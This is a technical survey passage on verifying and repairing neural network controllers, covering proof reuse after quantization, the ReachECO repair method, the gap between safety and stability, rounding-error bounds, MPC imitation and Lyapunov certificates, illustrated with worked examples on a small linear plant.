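Li and Li tested quantized versions of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 hidden neurons, on two standard input-output properties. They also pruned 20 percent of the connections from eight digit-recognition networks with at most 200 hidden neurons.

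| | Quantized ACAS Xu | Pruned digit recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Share of stored contradictions still valid | at least 90% in every case | 80–100% in about half the cases, below 20% in a sixth |
| Average speedup | 14.1 | 9.2 |
| Previously undecided cases solved | 34% | 19% |

Pruning invalidates more of the old proof than quantization does, because a contradiction may depend on a connection that was removed. In three pruned cases, reusing the old proof made verification much slower. Li and Li measured the speedups against their own basic solver without reuse, so the results don't show whether MUC-G4 is faster than a leading verifier starting from scratch.

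### Repairing a controller that fails

If the closed-loop proof fails, the decision that needs changing may come many steps before the violation. For example, if the controller for the small plant with a weak actuator (|u| ≤ 0.1) outputs zero at x = 0.49, the state moves to 0.588, which is still inside the safe set. Ten steps later the state leaves the safe set, even if the actuator pushes back at full strength the whole time. No better choice was available in those ten steps, so the repair has to change the output at x = 0.49.

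States from which no sequence of actions can avoid a violation form the losing set, here all states with |x| > 0.5. If the losing set is known, a repair method only has to look one step ahead. Often nobody knows it. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, present ReachECO, which finds the parts it needs during the repair. It works on controllers that divide the states into cells and apply one fixed action in each:

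1. Compute the reachable states forward, as a collection of boxes. Stop if a box leads to an unsafe state or into the known part of the losing set.
2. Look for another action in that box that avoids the problem. If there is none, go back one step and look for an action after which the controller can stay safe for two steps, then three, and so on. The search must find a safe reply for every box that an action can lead to.
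3. Store all the successful choices as a constraint on the controller. States with no way out join the known losing set.
4. Choose one action per cell so that all the constraints hold, preferring actions close to the original ones. If two constraints conflict, go further back and search again.
5. Change the affected cells and resume step 1 from the earliest step that the change could influence.

ReachECO stops when it has proved safety up to the chosen horizon, when it reaches a fixed point, which proves safety for all time, or when it can't find a repair. Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller it returns is safe as claimed. They also prove that the procedure terminates if the cells, actions and horizon are finite and the constraint solver finds every solution that exists. If it tries every action, it finds a repair whenever the computed enclosures allow one, though Kresse and colleagues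 call an exhaustive search "largely aspirational". A failed search can mean that the enclosures are too loose or that the tool tried too few actions.

The controllers are built from small lookup tables, which engineers can train by gradient descent and implement exactly as digital circuits. Each repair is an extra circuit that detects the affected cells and adds a stored correction to the output. The output in all other cells stays bit-for-bit identical.

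#### How much does a repair change?

The main test is a cruise controller following a car that moves at constant speed, with the gap and the relative speed as its two state variables. The starting states cover about 96 percent of the safe region with a closing gap of up to 100. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and reached a fixed point each time, so the proofs hold for unlimited time. The table compares ReachECO with other methods, some of them applied to ReLU networks. The times include verification where verification succeeded.

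| Method | Losing set given | Time (s) | Policy changed | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | 2 | 8.2% | yes |
| ReachECO, full braking as the only repair | no | 19 | 12.6% | yes |
| Fine-tuning, lookup-table controller | yes | 25 | 96.9% | yes |
| Fine-tuning, ReLU network | yes | 1,760 | 47.8% | yes |
| Local patch, ReLU network | yes | 88 | 1.2% | verifier can't handle the patched network |
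| Fine-tuning in simulation | no | 47 | 41.4% | no |

Fine-tuning changes outputs far from the fault, so each round needs a new check of the whole controller. The local patch changed the least, though partly because the ReLU network was safer to begin with. The fine-tuning in simulation never produced a controller that passed all its own test runs.

Knowing the losing set greatly reduces the search. With gaps up to 30, ReachECO took 163 seconds on average when it learned nothing about the losing set, 29 seconds when it built up the set during the repair, and 3 seconds when it had the exact set. With gaps up to 100 and only the unsafe set given, it had to search 11 or more steps ahead. Trying 11 actions at each step was infeasible, so Kresse and colleagues allowed only full braking. Choosing that restriction requires some knowledge of the plant, although nobody has to write down the envelope.

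On a version of the spacecraft docking benchmark, ReachECO repaired and verified three controllers until they docked. The controller with the most unsafe behavior in simulation needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. These results don't solve the competition problem, which requires a proof about a particular ReLU network.

A third controller, for a car steering around an obstacle, had no violations in 1,000 simulated runs, but its proof failed after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. Some of these cells may never have been dangerous, since a loose enclosure can make a safe action look unsafe. Any unnecessary changes do little harm in this example, but a very loose analysis could replace many good actions.

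All three tests have few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues consider higher dimensions the main challenge. The enclosures are also specific to each benchmark, and the soundness theorem assumes that they are correct. That assumption covers the enclosures for the motion between samples, which the team derived with help from generative AI and then reviewed.

### When is closeness the wrong requirement?

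Proving that a modified controller stays close to the original is useful for safety only if the original has a safety proof that tolerates small changes in the control input. The controller u = −0.2x keeps the small plant safe by holding the state exactly where it is. The copy u = −0.19x differs from it by at most 0.01 on the safe set, but it gives x⁺ = 1.01x, so a state starting at x = 1 leaves the safe set in one step. A correct proof that the two networks agree to within 0.01 would therefore not show that the copy is safe.

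A close copy also has the original's faults. If a copy of the faulty cruise-control network from the VerSAILLE study differed from it by only a tiny amount, the copy would choose nearly all the same forbidden actions. Passing an equivalence test would make it look better checked than it is.

Conversely, retraining may improve a controller so much that it fails the test. For the small plant, u = −1.3x gives x⁺ = −0.1x, which cuts the distance from the target by nine-tenths at each step, while the original controller cuts it by half. The two controllers differ by up to 0.6, which exceeds the error bound of 0.5, but the new controller's outputs still lie within the widest safe range in each of the four cells. For a retrained or distilled controller, it makes more sense to check the outputs directly against these ranges, or against a control envelope if one exists, and to reuse old proof steps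 where they still hold.

Light pruning is closer to quantization: the error bound remains practical, because differential verification is quick when the weights are similar.

A repaired controller's outputs should stay the same where the original was sound and must change where it was not. A patch like ReachECO's guarantees by construction that the sound outputs stay the same, but the old closed-loop proof may not apply, because a corrected action can send the plant into states the original never visited. ReachECO therefore recomputes the reachable sets after every change. If the engineer already has safe ranges that together form an invariant set, they only need to check the new actions in the patched cells, provided the original's outputs lie within the ranges everywhere else.

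## Does a controller that stays in the safe range also keep the system stable?

A controller that stays in the safe range does not necessarily keep the system stable, because the range guarantees only that the next state is safe, not that it is closer to the target. For example, in the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with target x = 0 and safe set [−1, 1], a controller can stay within its safe ranges at every step and never bring the state to zero.

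### Safe controllers that never settle

At x = 1, an output of −0.2 is within the widest safe range, but it holds the state at 1 forever, as in the clipping example. Finer cells don't help, because the upper limit at x = 1 is −0.2 for cells of any width. The target can still be asymptotically stable, since the definition only covers starts close to it. But staying in the safe range doesn't guarantee that every safe state returns to zero.

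An output of 0 near the target does more damage. The original network's outputs on the cell [0, 0.5] range from −0.35 to 0, so a controller that outputs 0 throughout this cell passes even the strict check against the observed range. But without control, the state grows by a fifth at each step, going from 0.01 to 0.55 in 22 steps. If the controller copies the original on [0.5, 1], the next step halves the state to 0.28 and the growth begins again, so the state keeps moving between 0.25 and 0.6. Every positive starting state, however small, ends up in this cycle, so the target is unstable.

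Any output range around the target has this weakness. The range must contain the output that holds the plant at the target (here 0), because the original network produces it. A derived controller may then give that same output at every state in the cell, so the plant gets no feedback there, and the loop is unstable if the plant is unstable without feedback. Finer cells confine the problem to a smaller region. In a cell of width w, any two outputs in the observed range differ by at most 0.7w, and the error analysis below shows that the state then ends up within 1.4w of zero, or within 0.14 for cells of width 0.1.

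Safety filters can cause the same problem in continuous time by creating the unwanted resting points described earlier. Ajeyemi and colleagues note that some filtered trajectories can even grow without bound. They add, citing earlier work, that choosing a different barrier function doesn't change whether such a resting point attracts nearby states.

### A stable loop can still be unsafe

The reverse implication fails too, because a stable loop can pass through an unsafe state on its way to the target. The loop x⁺ = 0.5x can't do this, since the distance from zero halves at every step, but a short delay changes that. Suppose the original controller reads each state one step late and outputs 0 at the first step, when it has no reading yet. The loop becomes

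x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t − 0.7x_{t−1}.

From x = 1, the state moves to 1.2, then to 0.74, 0.05, −0.46 and −0.59. The swings shrink by about 16 percent per step on average, so the state converges to zero. A smaller initial state produces proportionally smaller swings. The delayed loop is therefore asymptotically stable, even though its first step leaves the safe set.

*Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (Abate, Bessa and colleagues, 2017) describes such behaviour as typical of oscillatory dynamics. Its tool therefore designs linear controllers in two phases. It first picks a controller that passes an algebraic stability test, then checks safety for all permitted starting states, including the effects of rounding errors. If the safety check fails, the tool passes the counterexample back to the first phase. The median run time on the paper's benchmarks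 was 7.9 seconds.

Stability does guarantee safety when the system starts close enough to the target. The delayed loop, for example, is safe from every starting point within ±0.83. But stability guarantees only that some such region exists, so the engineer still has to compute its size.

### What an error bound guarantees

An error bound is more useful for stability than an output range, because it compares the two controllers at the same state. If |π′(x) − π(x)| ≤ ε, the small plant follows x⁺ = 0.5x + e with |e| ≤ ε. Each step halves the distance from zero and adds at most ε, so after t steps

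|x_t| ≤ 0.5ᵗ|x₀| + 2ε(1 − 0.5ᵗ).

The first term decays to zero, so the state ends up within 2ε of zero, which is called practical stability. The bound can't be improved without knowing more about the error, because a constant error e = ε makes the plant settle at exactly 2ε.

An ε taken from a safety proof is usually too large for this purpose. The small plant is safe with ε = 0.5, but then the region |x| ≤ 2ε is the whole safe set. To make the state settle within a distance r of the target, the engineer needs ε ≤ r/2. For the fixed-point copies of the original network, the error bounds give:

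| Fractional bits | Error bound ε | State ends up within |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.278 | 0.556 |
| 4 | 0.118 | 0.236 |
| 5 | 0.065 | 0.130 |
| 6 | 0.039 | 0.078 |

Three fractional bits are enough for safety, but by this calculation it takes six to settle within 0.1.

### Why rounding makes the state oscillate

Suppose the controller computes −0.7x exactly and then rounds the result to the nearest multiple of 0.1. The error is at most 0.05, so the state must end up within 0.1 of zero. But it doesn't settle there. When |x| is below 0.05/0.7 ≈ 0.071, the output rounds to zero and the plant runs without control. From x = 0.01, this happens:

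1. The state grows for 11 steps and reaches 0.0743.
2. The controller now outputs −0.1, which moves the state to −0.0108.
3. The state grows in the negative direction for another 11 steps and reaches −0.0805.
4. The controller outputs 0.1, which moves the state to 0.0034, and the growth starts again.

The oscillation continues indefinitely unless the state lands exactly on zero. It never exceeds 0.086, which is within the bound of 0.1.

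For many machines an oscillation this small is harmless. Abate and colleagues require stability only as a means to safety, so they accept a controller if the state converges to a neighbourhood of the target that lies inside the safe set. They also review research on quantized feedback, in which the controller works with rounded values. Some studies use invariant sets to bound how much rounding affects stabilization, and some bound the effect over a finite time. Others found that low precision shifts the closed-loop dynamics, makes the state settle away from the target and can eventually destabilize the loop.

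### Errors that shrink near the target

Convergence returns if the error gets smaller as the state approaches the target. If |e| ≤ L|x|, then

|x⁺| ≤ (0.5 + L)|x|,

and the state converges to zero whenever L is below 0.5. At L = 0.5 the bound permits u = −0.2x, which holds every state where it is. The truncated copy u = −0.6875x has L = 0.0125 and shrinks the state by a factor of 0.5125 per step, nearly as fast as the original.

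How the rounding error scales with the output matters more than how large the error gets. If the controller rounds its output to the nearest power of two instead of the nearest multiple of 0.1, it outputs −0.5 instead of −0.7 at x = 1. This error of 0.2 is four times the largest error of the finer rounding. But the error is never more than a third of the exact output, so L is at most 0.7/3 ≈ 0.23, and the state converges to zero. Floating-point rounding also keeps the error within a fixed fraction of the number being rounded, down to the smallest number the format can hold.

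A network trained to imitate another controller is usually slightly wrong at the target itself, and its error also changes from state to state. If the error e satisfies |e| ≤ L|x| + ε, the state of the small plant ends up within ε/(0.5 − L) of zero. A constant offset causes no oscillation, but it makes the plant settle away from zero. For example, u = −0.7x + 0.01 brings the state to 0.02.

### The general form: input-to-state stability

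The inequality for |x_t| above is an instance of input-to-state stability. A closed loop has this property if every trajectory satisfies

|x_t| ≤ β(|x₀|, t) + γ(largest |e| so far).

Here β bounds the effect of the starting state and fades to zero with time, and γ bounds the effect of the error and is zero when there is no error. In the small plant, β = 0.5ᵗ|x₀| and γ = 2ε. If the error is always zero, the definition reduces to asymptotic stability. If the error fades with time, the state also converges.

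A linear plant with a stabilizing linear controller has this property for errors of any size. If the actuator is limited, as in the earlier example with |u| ≤ 0.1, the property may hold only for small errors and nearby starting states. An engineer who wants to replace a controller therefore has to find out how much error the closed loop tolerates and from which starting states.

### Networks that imitate a predictive controller

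Most published tests of this kind concern networks that imitate model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller solves an optimization problem at every step:

1. It reads the current state.
2. It finds the sequence of N future inputs with the lowest predicted cost, within the limits on states and inputs. The cost adds up a stage cost ℓ(x, u) for each step and a terminal cost for the last predicted state, which must lie in a terminal set around the target.
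3. It applies the first input of the sequence, then starts again from the new state.

The stability proof uses a simple controller, typically linear, that keeps the plant inside the terminal set and lowers the terminal cost by at least the stage cost at each step. After the first input, the rest of the old plan followed by one input from the simple controller is a valid plan for the new state. This plan's total cost is lower than the old plan's by at least the stage cost of the first step, and the optimal plan's total cost is no higher. The optimal cost V(x) therefore falls at every step until the state reaches the target.

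The small plant's original controller is a predictive controller in this sense. With a horizon of one step, a stage cost of x² + (25/14)u² and a terminal cost of 2.5x², the best input is exactly u = −0.7x. The optimal cost is V(x) = 2.5x², which falls to 0.625x² after one step.

Solving the problem online may take too long, so engineers train a network on many solved examples and run it instead. The reference controller then takes the role of the original network, although it isn't a network.

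### Building in a tolerance for the network's error

One way to keep the guarantee is to design the reference controller so that it keeps the system safe and practically stable under any input error up to a chosen limit. If the network's error stays below that limit, the guarantee also holds for the network.

For linear plants, a solver can compute the network's largest error exactly, meaning the largest difference between its output and that of a reference predictive controller. In *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022) write both a ReLU network and a predictive controller with quadratic costs as linear constraints with binary variables. They then solve one mixed-integer program to find the largest error over all states in a region. They tested the method on a DC-DC converter, a circuit that changes one voltage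 into another. Their reference controller was tube MPC, which plans with tightened limits so that the real state can deviate from the plan without breaking the original ones. The error of a network with two layers of 50 neurons stayed within the allowed maximum at every state where the reference controller could find a plan.

An exact search is much harder for nonlinear plants, so Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) test the network on random trajectories in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*. They assume that the effect of an input on the next state has a known bound, and that a local controller can bring neighbouring trajectories together. Each test starts from a random state and runs the network until the plant reaches the terminal set. The trajectory passes if the network's error stays within the limit at every state along it. Testing whole trajectories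 avoids the problem with measuring agreement by volume, because it gives the right weight to the states that the loop visits.

Their example is a chemical reactor that the controller must hold at an unstable operating point by adjusting the coolant flow. Of 34,980 trajectories, 99.87 percent passed. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far an observed frequency can be from the true probability at a given confidence level. At 99 percent confidence, the margin is 0.87 percentage points, so the loop is safe and stable from at least 99 percent of random starts. Sampling, training and testing took about 500 hours. The trained network then computed each output in 3 milliseconds, compared with 0.71 seconds for the optimizer.

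The stated confidence is slightly too high. Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the tester chooses the number of trajectories in advance, but the procedure adds trajectories until the test passes, so a poor network gets several chances to pass. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by confirming each pass with a fresh sample. It also replaces Hoeffding's inequality with a version of Bernstein's that uses the observed variance, which raised the guaranteed share from 90.17 to 90.47 percent on 100,000 trajectories. The gain is larger with fewer trajectories.

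#### Switching controllers near the target

In all three methods, tolerance to error gives only practical stability, because a persistent error can keep the state away from the target. The machine has to switch to a linear controller near the target to get asymptotic stability. Yu and colleagues warn that this switch can jolt the system.

The region where the switch happens has to be large enough for the state to reach it. The theorem of Schwan and colleagues allows the network's error to equal the tolerated limit, but in the small plant, an error of that size can keep the state outside the region forever. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the switch happens at |x| ≤ 0.2, the smallest region that the state is guaranteed never to leave under the linear controller with such errors. If the network outputs −0.7x + 0.1 outside this region, the state moves from x = 1 to 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25, and keeps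 approaching 0.2 without reaching it, so the switch never happens. If the error is strictly below the limit, as it is for the converter network, the state enters the region after finitely many steps.

On hardware that uses fixed-point arithmetic, the linear controller's output rounds to zero near the target, so a plant that is unstable without control starts oscillating again. Switching to the linear controller gives asymptotic stability only if the arithmetic is exact or its error shrinks as the state approaches the target.

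### Checking the cost directly

Limiting the error can rule out a good network, because a large error may be harmless in some states. The alternative is to check that the reference controller's optimal cost still falls when the network sets the input.

Suppose the input the network chooses at state x is off by e, and the best possible plan follows. In the small plant, the total cost is then (30/7)e² ≈ 4.29e² above the optimal cost. After the step, its stage cost is no longer part of the remaining cost, so the optimal cost falls if the extra cost is smaller than the stage cost. With |e| ≤ L|x|, this condition holds for every L below 0.5, the same limit as before.

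Schwan and colleagues turn this condition into a mixed-integer quadratic program, which searches for the state where the cost falls least. The program is harder to solve than the search for the largest error because its objective isn't convex. But they used it to verify a converter network whose error reached 0.24 near the upper voltage limit, even though the input only ranges from 0 to 1. The network's unusual second layer solves a small optimization problem. The network runs on an inexpensive microcontroller in at most 27.5 microseconds, well within the 100-microsecond control period. The proof covers starting states in a region around the target, but only a small part of this region can be computed with certainty.

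They also compared the cost check with an earlier test by Fabiani and Goulart, which uses two thresholds. If the error is below the first, the state reaches a neighbourhood of the target. To prove convergence to the target itself, the test also limits the Lipschitz constant of the error, which is the steepest rate at which the error changes between states. The example was a double integrator, a mass whose acceleration the controller sets between −1 and 1:

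| Claim | Largest error allowed | Largest Lipschitz constant allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches a neighbourhood | 0.1673 | no limit |
| Converges to the target | 0.0010 | 0.0436 |

Large enough networks passed the first test, but none passed the second because their Lipschitz constants were generally orders of magnitude too high. The cost check proved asymptotic stability for most of the same networks, including small ones that had failed the first test.

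A likely reason is that a Lipschitz constant measures how steeply the error changes, while convergence depends on how large the error is relative to the distance from the target, |x|. In the small plant, an error that zigzags by 0.001 around x = 0.5 can have a slope of 10 but is only 0.2 percent of |x|. It would fail the Lipschitz test, although it hardly affects convergence.

#### Cost checks for nonlinear plants

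Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, prove a version for nonlinear plants. Let qx² be a lower bound on the stage cost, and suppose the network's plan costs at most ηx² + β more than the optimal one, with η below q. The optimal cost then satisfies

V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − (q − η)x² + β.

V(x) falls wherever the state is far enough from the target. If V(x) lies between ax² and bx², the state ends up within √(bβ/(a(q − η))) of the target. If β = 0, the loop is asymptotically stable. With several state variables, x² stands for the squared distance from the target.

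The theorem's bounds are close to the true ones for the small plant, where q = 1 and a = b = 2.5. If the error is at most ε, then η = 0 and β = 4.29ε², so the theorem guarantees that the state ends up within 2.07ε, while the true bound is 2ε. If the error is at most L|x|, then β = 0 and η = 4.29L², so the theorem guarantees convergence for L below 0.483, while the true limit is 0.5.

The theorem requires the network's plan to respect all the limits on states and inputs, but a network that imitates an optimizer often violates them. In the example, a network of 200 neurons planned ten pump inputs for a pair of connected water tanks, and only 39 percent of its plans were valid. A correction procedure that solves up to ten simpler optimization problems raised this to 99.9 percent. The corrected controller took 1.3 milliseconds on average, about a hundredth of the full optimizer's time. Wang and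 colleagues also build the network so that its output at the target is exactly right, which removes the constant offset described above.

Bounding the extra cost over a whole region is difficult. Wang and colleagues divide the region into cells and use 165 random states to fit a linear upper bound on the network's cost in each cell. With 99 percent confidence, the resulting bound on the extra cost holds for at least 95 percent of the states in the cell. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish the closed-loop result, because the theorem requires a bound that holds at every state. The 99 percent confidence also applies to each cell separately. The search examined up to 200 cells, so the 1 percent chances of error could add up to more than 100 percent, which gives no useful confidence level for the whole region.

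In this example, β was zero over much of the region and positive mainly near the target. These positive values come partly from the method. The cost curves upward from zero at the target, so a linear upper bound must lie above it somewhere nearby, which makes β positive even for a perfect controller. The method can therefore show at most practical stability, unless the engineer treats the states near the target separately.

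### How much error do these methods allow?

The table compares the examples. The percentages give the allowed error as a share of the full range of the input.

| Method | Plant | Error allowed | Result for the network | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwan and colleagues, error limit | converter, linear model | 0.1 (10%) | largest error 0.073 | certain |
| Schwan and colleagues, cost check | converter, linear model | no fixed limit | largest error 0.24 | certain |
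| Hertneck and colleagues | reactor, nonlinear | 0.0051 (0.26%) | within the limit on 99.87% of trajectories | probabilistic |
| Yu and colleagues | two-variable benchmark, nonlinear | 0.00026 (0.0065%) | within the limit on 90.95% of trajectories | probabilistic |
| Wang and colleagues | water tanks, nonlinear | limit on extra cost | bound small but positive | probabilistic, closed loop not covered |

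Results called "certain" are certain only for the plant model. The converter proofs use linearized equations, so they don't account for how the real circuit differs from them.

The percentages are only a rough guide because the plants differ, but the way each method tracks the error explains much of the gap. Yu and colleagues use a Lipschitz bound, which assumes that every step can enlarge a deviation by a factor of up to 1.2, or about 2.5 over their five-step horizon. The reactor controller plans 180 steps ahead, and the same growth rate would compound to more than 10¹⁴. Hertneck and colleagues calculate that an earlier method based on Lipschitz bounds would have allowed an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹ for the reactor, which no network could meet. They instead assume that a local controller brings neighbouring trajectories together, so the effect of an error shrinks along the plan.

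Training a network to meet a strict error limit also takes a lot of computation. Yu and colleagues used eight hidden layers and six million solved examples, and about 9 percent of the test trajectories still exceeded the limit. Yet in their 500,000 simulations from random starting points, with the switch to a linear controller near the target, every run converged without breaking a constraint. For this plant, the error limit is probably much stricter than stability requires.

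## How is stability itself proved?

The tests in the previous section compared a network with a controller already known to be stable. Without such a reference, one has to find a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of how far the state still has to go. Let S be a bounded set that the closed loop x⁺ = f(x, π(x)) never leaves. A continuous V has to meet two conditions:

1. V is zero at the target and positive at every other state in S.
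2. For some κ between 0 and 1, V(f(x, π(x))) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S.

V then shrinks by at least a fraction κ at each step, so V tends to zero and the state tends to the target. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states that converge to the target, and S is guaranteed to be part of it.

For the small plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, we can take V = x². Under the original controller u = −0.7x, V goes from x² to 0.25x² in one step, so κ can be as large as 0.75.

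### An output range that narrows to a point

With any other controller, V falls exactly when |1.2x + u| < |x|. For x > 0 this means

−2.2x < u < −0.2x,

and for x < 0 the signs are reversed. Stability is therefore also an output specification, like the control envelope for safety. At x = 1 the two agree, apart from the endpoints. But the safety envelope has width 2 at every state, while this interval has width 2|x|. At x = 0.01, safety allows any output from −1.012 to 0.988, and the decrease of V requires one between −0.022 and −0.002.

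An output range of fixed width cannot fit into an interval that shrinks to zero width. On a cell [a, b] of positive states, a single range must lie between −2.2a and −0.2b, which is possible only if b is less than 11a, so no such range exists for a cell that starts at zero.

One can almost prove stability by using cells that get smaller toward the target, which is zero here. On [a, 2a], any output from −2.1a to −0.6a cuts the distance from zero by at least a tenth, and the original network's outputs (−1.4a to −0.7a) are within that range. Ten such cells on each side, starting with [0.5, 1], reach down to about 0.001. Adding more cells narrows the remaining gap around zero but never closes it. If the outputs in the gap are also small, at most 0.7 times its half-width, the state ends up within 0.002 of zero.

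### Why a falling V is not enough

For most systems V = x² is too simple. In the delayed loop of the previous section, x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t − 0.7x_{t−1}, the state rises from 1 to 1.2 before it converges, so x² rises too. The next state depends on two numbers, the current value x and the previous one y. A function that works is

V = x² − 1.2xy + 0.7y².

The function equals (x − 0.6y)² + 0.34y², so it is positive away from the target. Its value falls by exactly 30 percent at every step. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, its value goes from 1 to 0.7 to 0.49.

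The set S matters as much as V. Suppose a nonlinearity in the small plant changes the closed loop to x⁺ = 0.5x + x². With V = x²,

V(x⁺) − V(x) = x²(x² + x − 0.75),

which is negative for every x between −1.5 and 0.5 except zero. Yet a start at −1.2 moves to 0.84, then to 1.13, and keeps growing. V fell on the first step, but the state landed where V no longer falls. The remedy is to use a sublevel set, the set of all states where V is below some level ρ. With ρ = 0.25, this is |x| < 0.5. V falls throughout that set, so no trajectory can climb out of it. The true region of attraction runs from −1 to 0.5, so the certificate misses a third of it.

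### The query a verifier answers

As with a safety condition, a tool can combine the network, the plant and V into one expression and bound it. Most such tools accept only boxes as input sets, but a sublevel set is rarely a box. In their tutorial on the verifier α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues therefore choose a box B around the target and ask whether every x in B satisfies

V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(f(x, π(x))) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and f(x, π(x)) is in B.

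If the answer is yes, the part of the box where V < ρ is invariant and belongs to the region of attraction.

Requiring the next state to be in B is less restrictive than requiring the sublevel set to fit inside B. For the delayed loop, let B be the box |x| ≤ 1, |y| ≤ 1. The largest sublevel set inside B has ρ = 0.34, which covers starting values of x up to 0.58 when y = 0. With the next-state requirement, the query succeeds up to ρ ≈ 0.69 and covers starting values up to 0.83, almost exactly the true limit.

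For a continuous-time plant, V must decrease along the direction of motion, and the motion must not point out of the box at any state on the box's boundary that lies inside the sublevel set.

### Why do the proofs stop just short of the target?

Close to the target, V(x) and V(x⁺) both approach zero, and their difference becomes smaller than the error in their bounds. On a cell [a, b] of positive states, the original network gives V(x) ≥ a² and V(x⁺) ≤ 0.25b², which proves the decrease if b < 2a. On [0, b] the same bounds are 0 and 0.25b², so the proof fails. Splitting that cell produces another that touches zero, so branch and bound would never finish. Rounding errors in the verifier add to the problem, because at a distance of 10⁻⁸ from the target, x² is only 10⁻¹⁶.

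One option is to tolerate a small violation of the decrease condition. The introductory code example in the tutorial accepts any state where V(x⁺) − 0.9V(x) is below 10⁻⁶. In the small plant, a controller that always outputs 0 passes this test for |x| up to 0.0013, even though the state grows under that controller.

The other approach is to leave out a small neighbourhood of the target. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) compare four tools whose excluded radii range from 10⁻⁶ to about 0.1. Such a proof does not show whether the state converges, settles at an offset or oscillates inside that neighbourhood.

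In discrete time, the state might even jump out of the excluded ball. The earlier controller that outputs 1 when |x| ≤ 0.01 and otherwise equals the original would pass every check outside that ball, yet it sends the state out of the safe set. The engineer therefore also has to check where one step from inside the ball can lead. A continuous trajectory can't jump, and the tutorial's continuous-time theorem excludes a small sublevel set V ≤ c₁ instead of a ball. It proves that trajectories enter this set in finite time and never leave, which is practical stability.

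### Closing the gap with a linear analysis

Near the target, a smooth closed loop behaves almost like a linear one, x⁺ = Ax. If all eigenvalues of A are smaller than 1 in size, some quadratic function V decreases at each step of the linear loop by an amount proportional to the squared distance from the target. The effect of the nonlinear terms on V shrinks faster than that, so they can't reverse the decrease close to the target. For example, the loop x⁺ = 0.5x + x² is stable near 0 with V = x². Dividing the change in V by x² leaves x² + x − 0.75, which equals −0.75 at the target and stays negative up to x = 0.5, so the check doesn't have to exclude a small region around the target.

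*Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (2026) does this in several dimensions. Along each direction from the target, the change in V is r² times a quadratic in the distance r, and that quadratic is negative at r = 0. V therefore decreases at every distance below the quadratic's positive root, and the most restrictive direction determines the certified sublevel set. For one controller, this set contains 88.4 percent of randomly drawn starts, although only 0.52 percent diverge in simulation. The paper searches for the most restrictive direction using a dense sample with local refinement, so the size of the set is a careful numerical estimate and not quite a proof.

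The two kinds of proof can be combined only if the set certified by the linear analysis contains the sublevel set that the outer proof shows the state will enter. The linear analysis then guarantees that the state converges to the target.

A ReLU network is exactly linear near the target if none of its neurons switches there. Both neurons of the original network switch at x = 0, but its stability proof can use scaling instead. The network has no bias terms, so multiplying the state by any c > 0 multiplies the output by c. With a linear plant and a quadratic V, this multiplies the change in V by c². A proof that V decreases for 0.5 ≤ |x| ≤ 1 therefore also covers every smaller state except the target itself. The same scaling works in any number of dimensions.

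For linear plants and controllers without constants, *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) avoids splitting the states. It searches for a quadratic V by solving a matrix inequality, which is a convex problem when the controller and decay rate are fixed. If it finds such a V, the loop converges exponentially from every starting state. But the test assumes only that each neuron's output lies between two multiples of its input, a condition called a sector. For the original network, this also allows both neurons to output zero, which leaves the plant uncontrolled, so the test would fail even though the loop is stable.

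### One program extended step by step

Karg and Lucia, in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (2020), prove stability without searching for a Lyapunov function. They start from the mixed-integer program that computes the exact output range of a ReLU network and extend it for a linear plant:

1. Maximise the network's output over the starting set. If the result is within the actuator's limits, the input constraints hold.
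2. Add the plant equation and maximise the next state in each direction that bounds the starting set. If the next state always lies in the starting set, that set is invariant and the state constraints hold forever.
3. Chain k copies of the network and plant. If every trajectory is inside a suitable region around the target after k steps, the loop converges.

The region in step 3 has to be an invariant set on which the network acts as a single linear controller. The network's output at the target must be exactly the one that holds the plant still, and the eigenvalues of the closed loop in this region must have magnitude less than 1.

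A trained network rarely meets these conditions, so Karg and Lucia adjust its last layer. They solve a small convex program to find the smallest change that makes the network equal to the linear-quadratic regulator (the optimal linear controller for a quadratic cost) near the target. The hidden layers keep their weights, so the boundaries between the linear regions don't move. In their simulation, only the adjusted controller brought the state all the way to the target.

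Their example has two state variables and a network of ten neurons, plus two that enforce the input limits. Every trajectory reaches the linear region within six steps, so the final program has up to 72 binary variables. That is manageable, but the number grows with both the size of the network and k. They call the plant a double integrator, but the matrix they print describes an undamped oscillator. The printed plant is still stable near the target under their linear controller, with eigenvalues of magnitude 0.43.

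As the paper also notes, a network without constants automatically gives the right output at the target. But the first-layer neurons of such a network all switch at the target, so no single linear region surrounds it and the method cannot complete its final step. The original two-neuron network has this problem, but the rewritten version from the section on output ranges avoids it because its neurons switch at −1 and −2.

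### Training a network and its certificate together

When nobody knows a suitable V, engineers often train a second network to serve as one, sometimes together with the controller. The usual method, counterexample-guided synthesis, trains V on sampled states, runs a verifier, adds any violating states it finds to the training data, and repeats until the verifier finds none.

Li and colleagues report that training on counterexamples typically needs a carefully chosen starting point and can produce networks that are hard to verify. They prefer certified training, which uses the verifier's bounds in the training objective and trains on boxes instead of points. For each box, the verifier computes a guaranteed upper bound on the worst violation, and gradient steps on the weights lower that bound. The method splits boxes that remain unproved. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, the resulting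 model was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

The continuous-time condition also fails if V has a flat point away from the target, because V's rate of change there is zero whatever the controller does. In *PolarNet*, Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026) attribute some training failures to the lack of any guarantee against such points, and propose a network that has only one flat point by construction.

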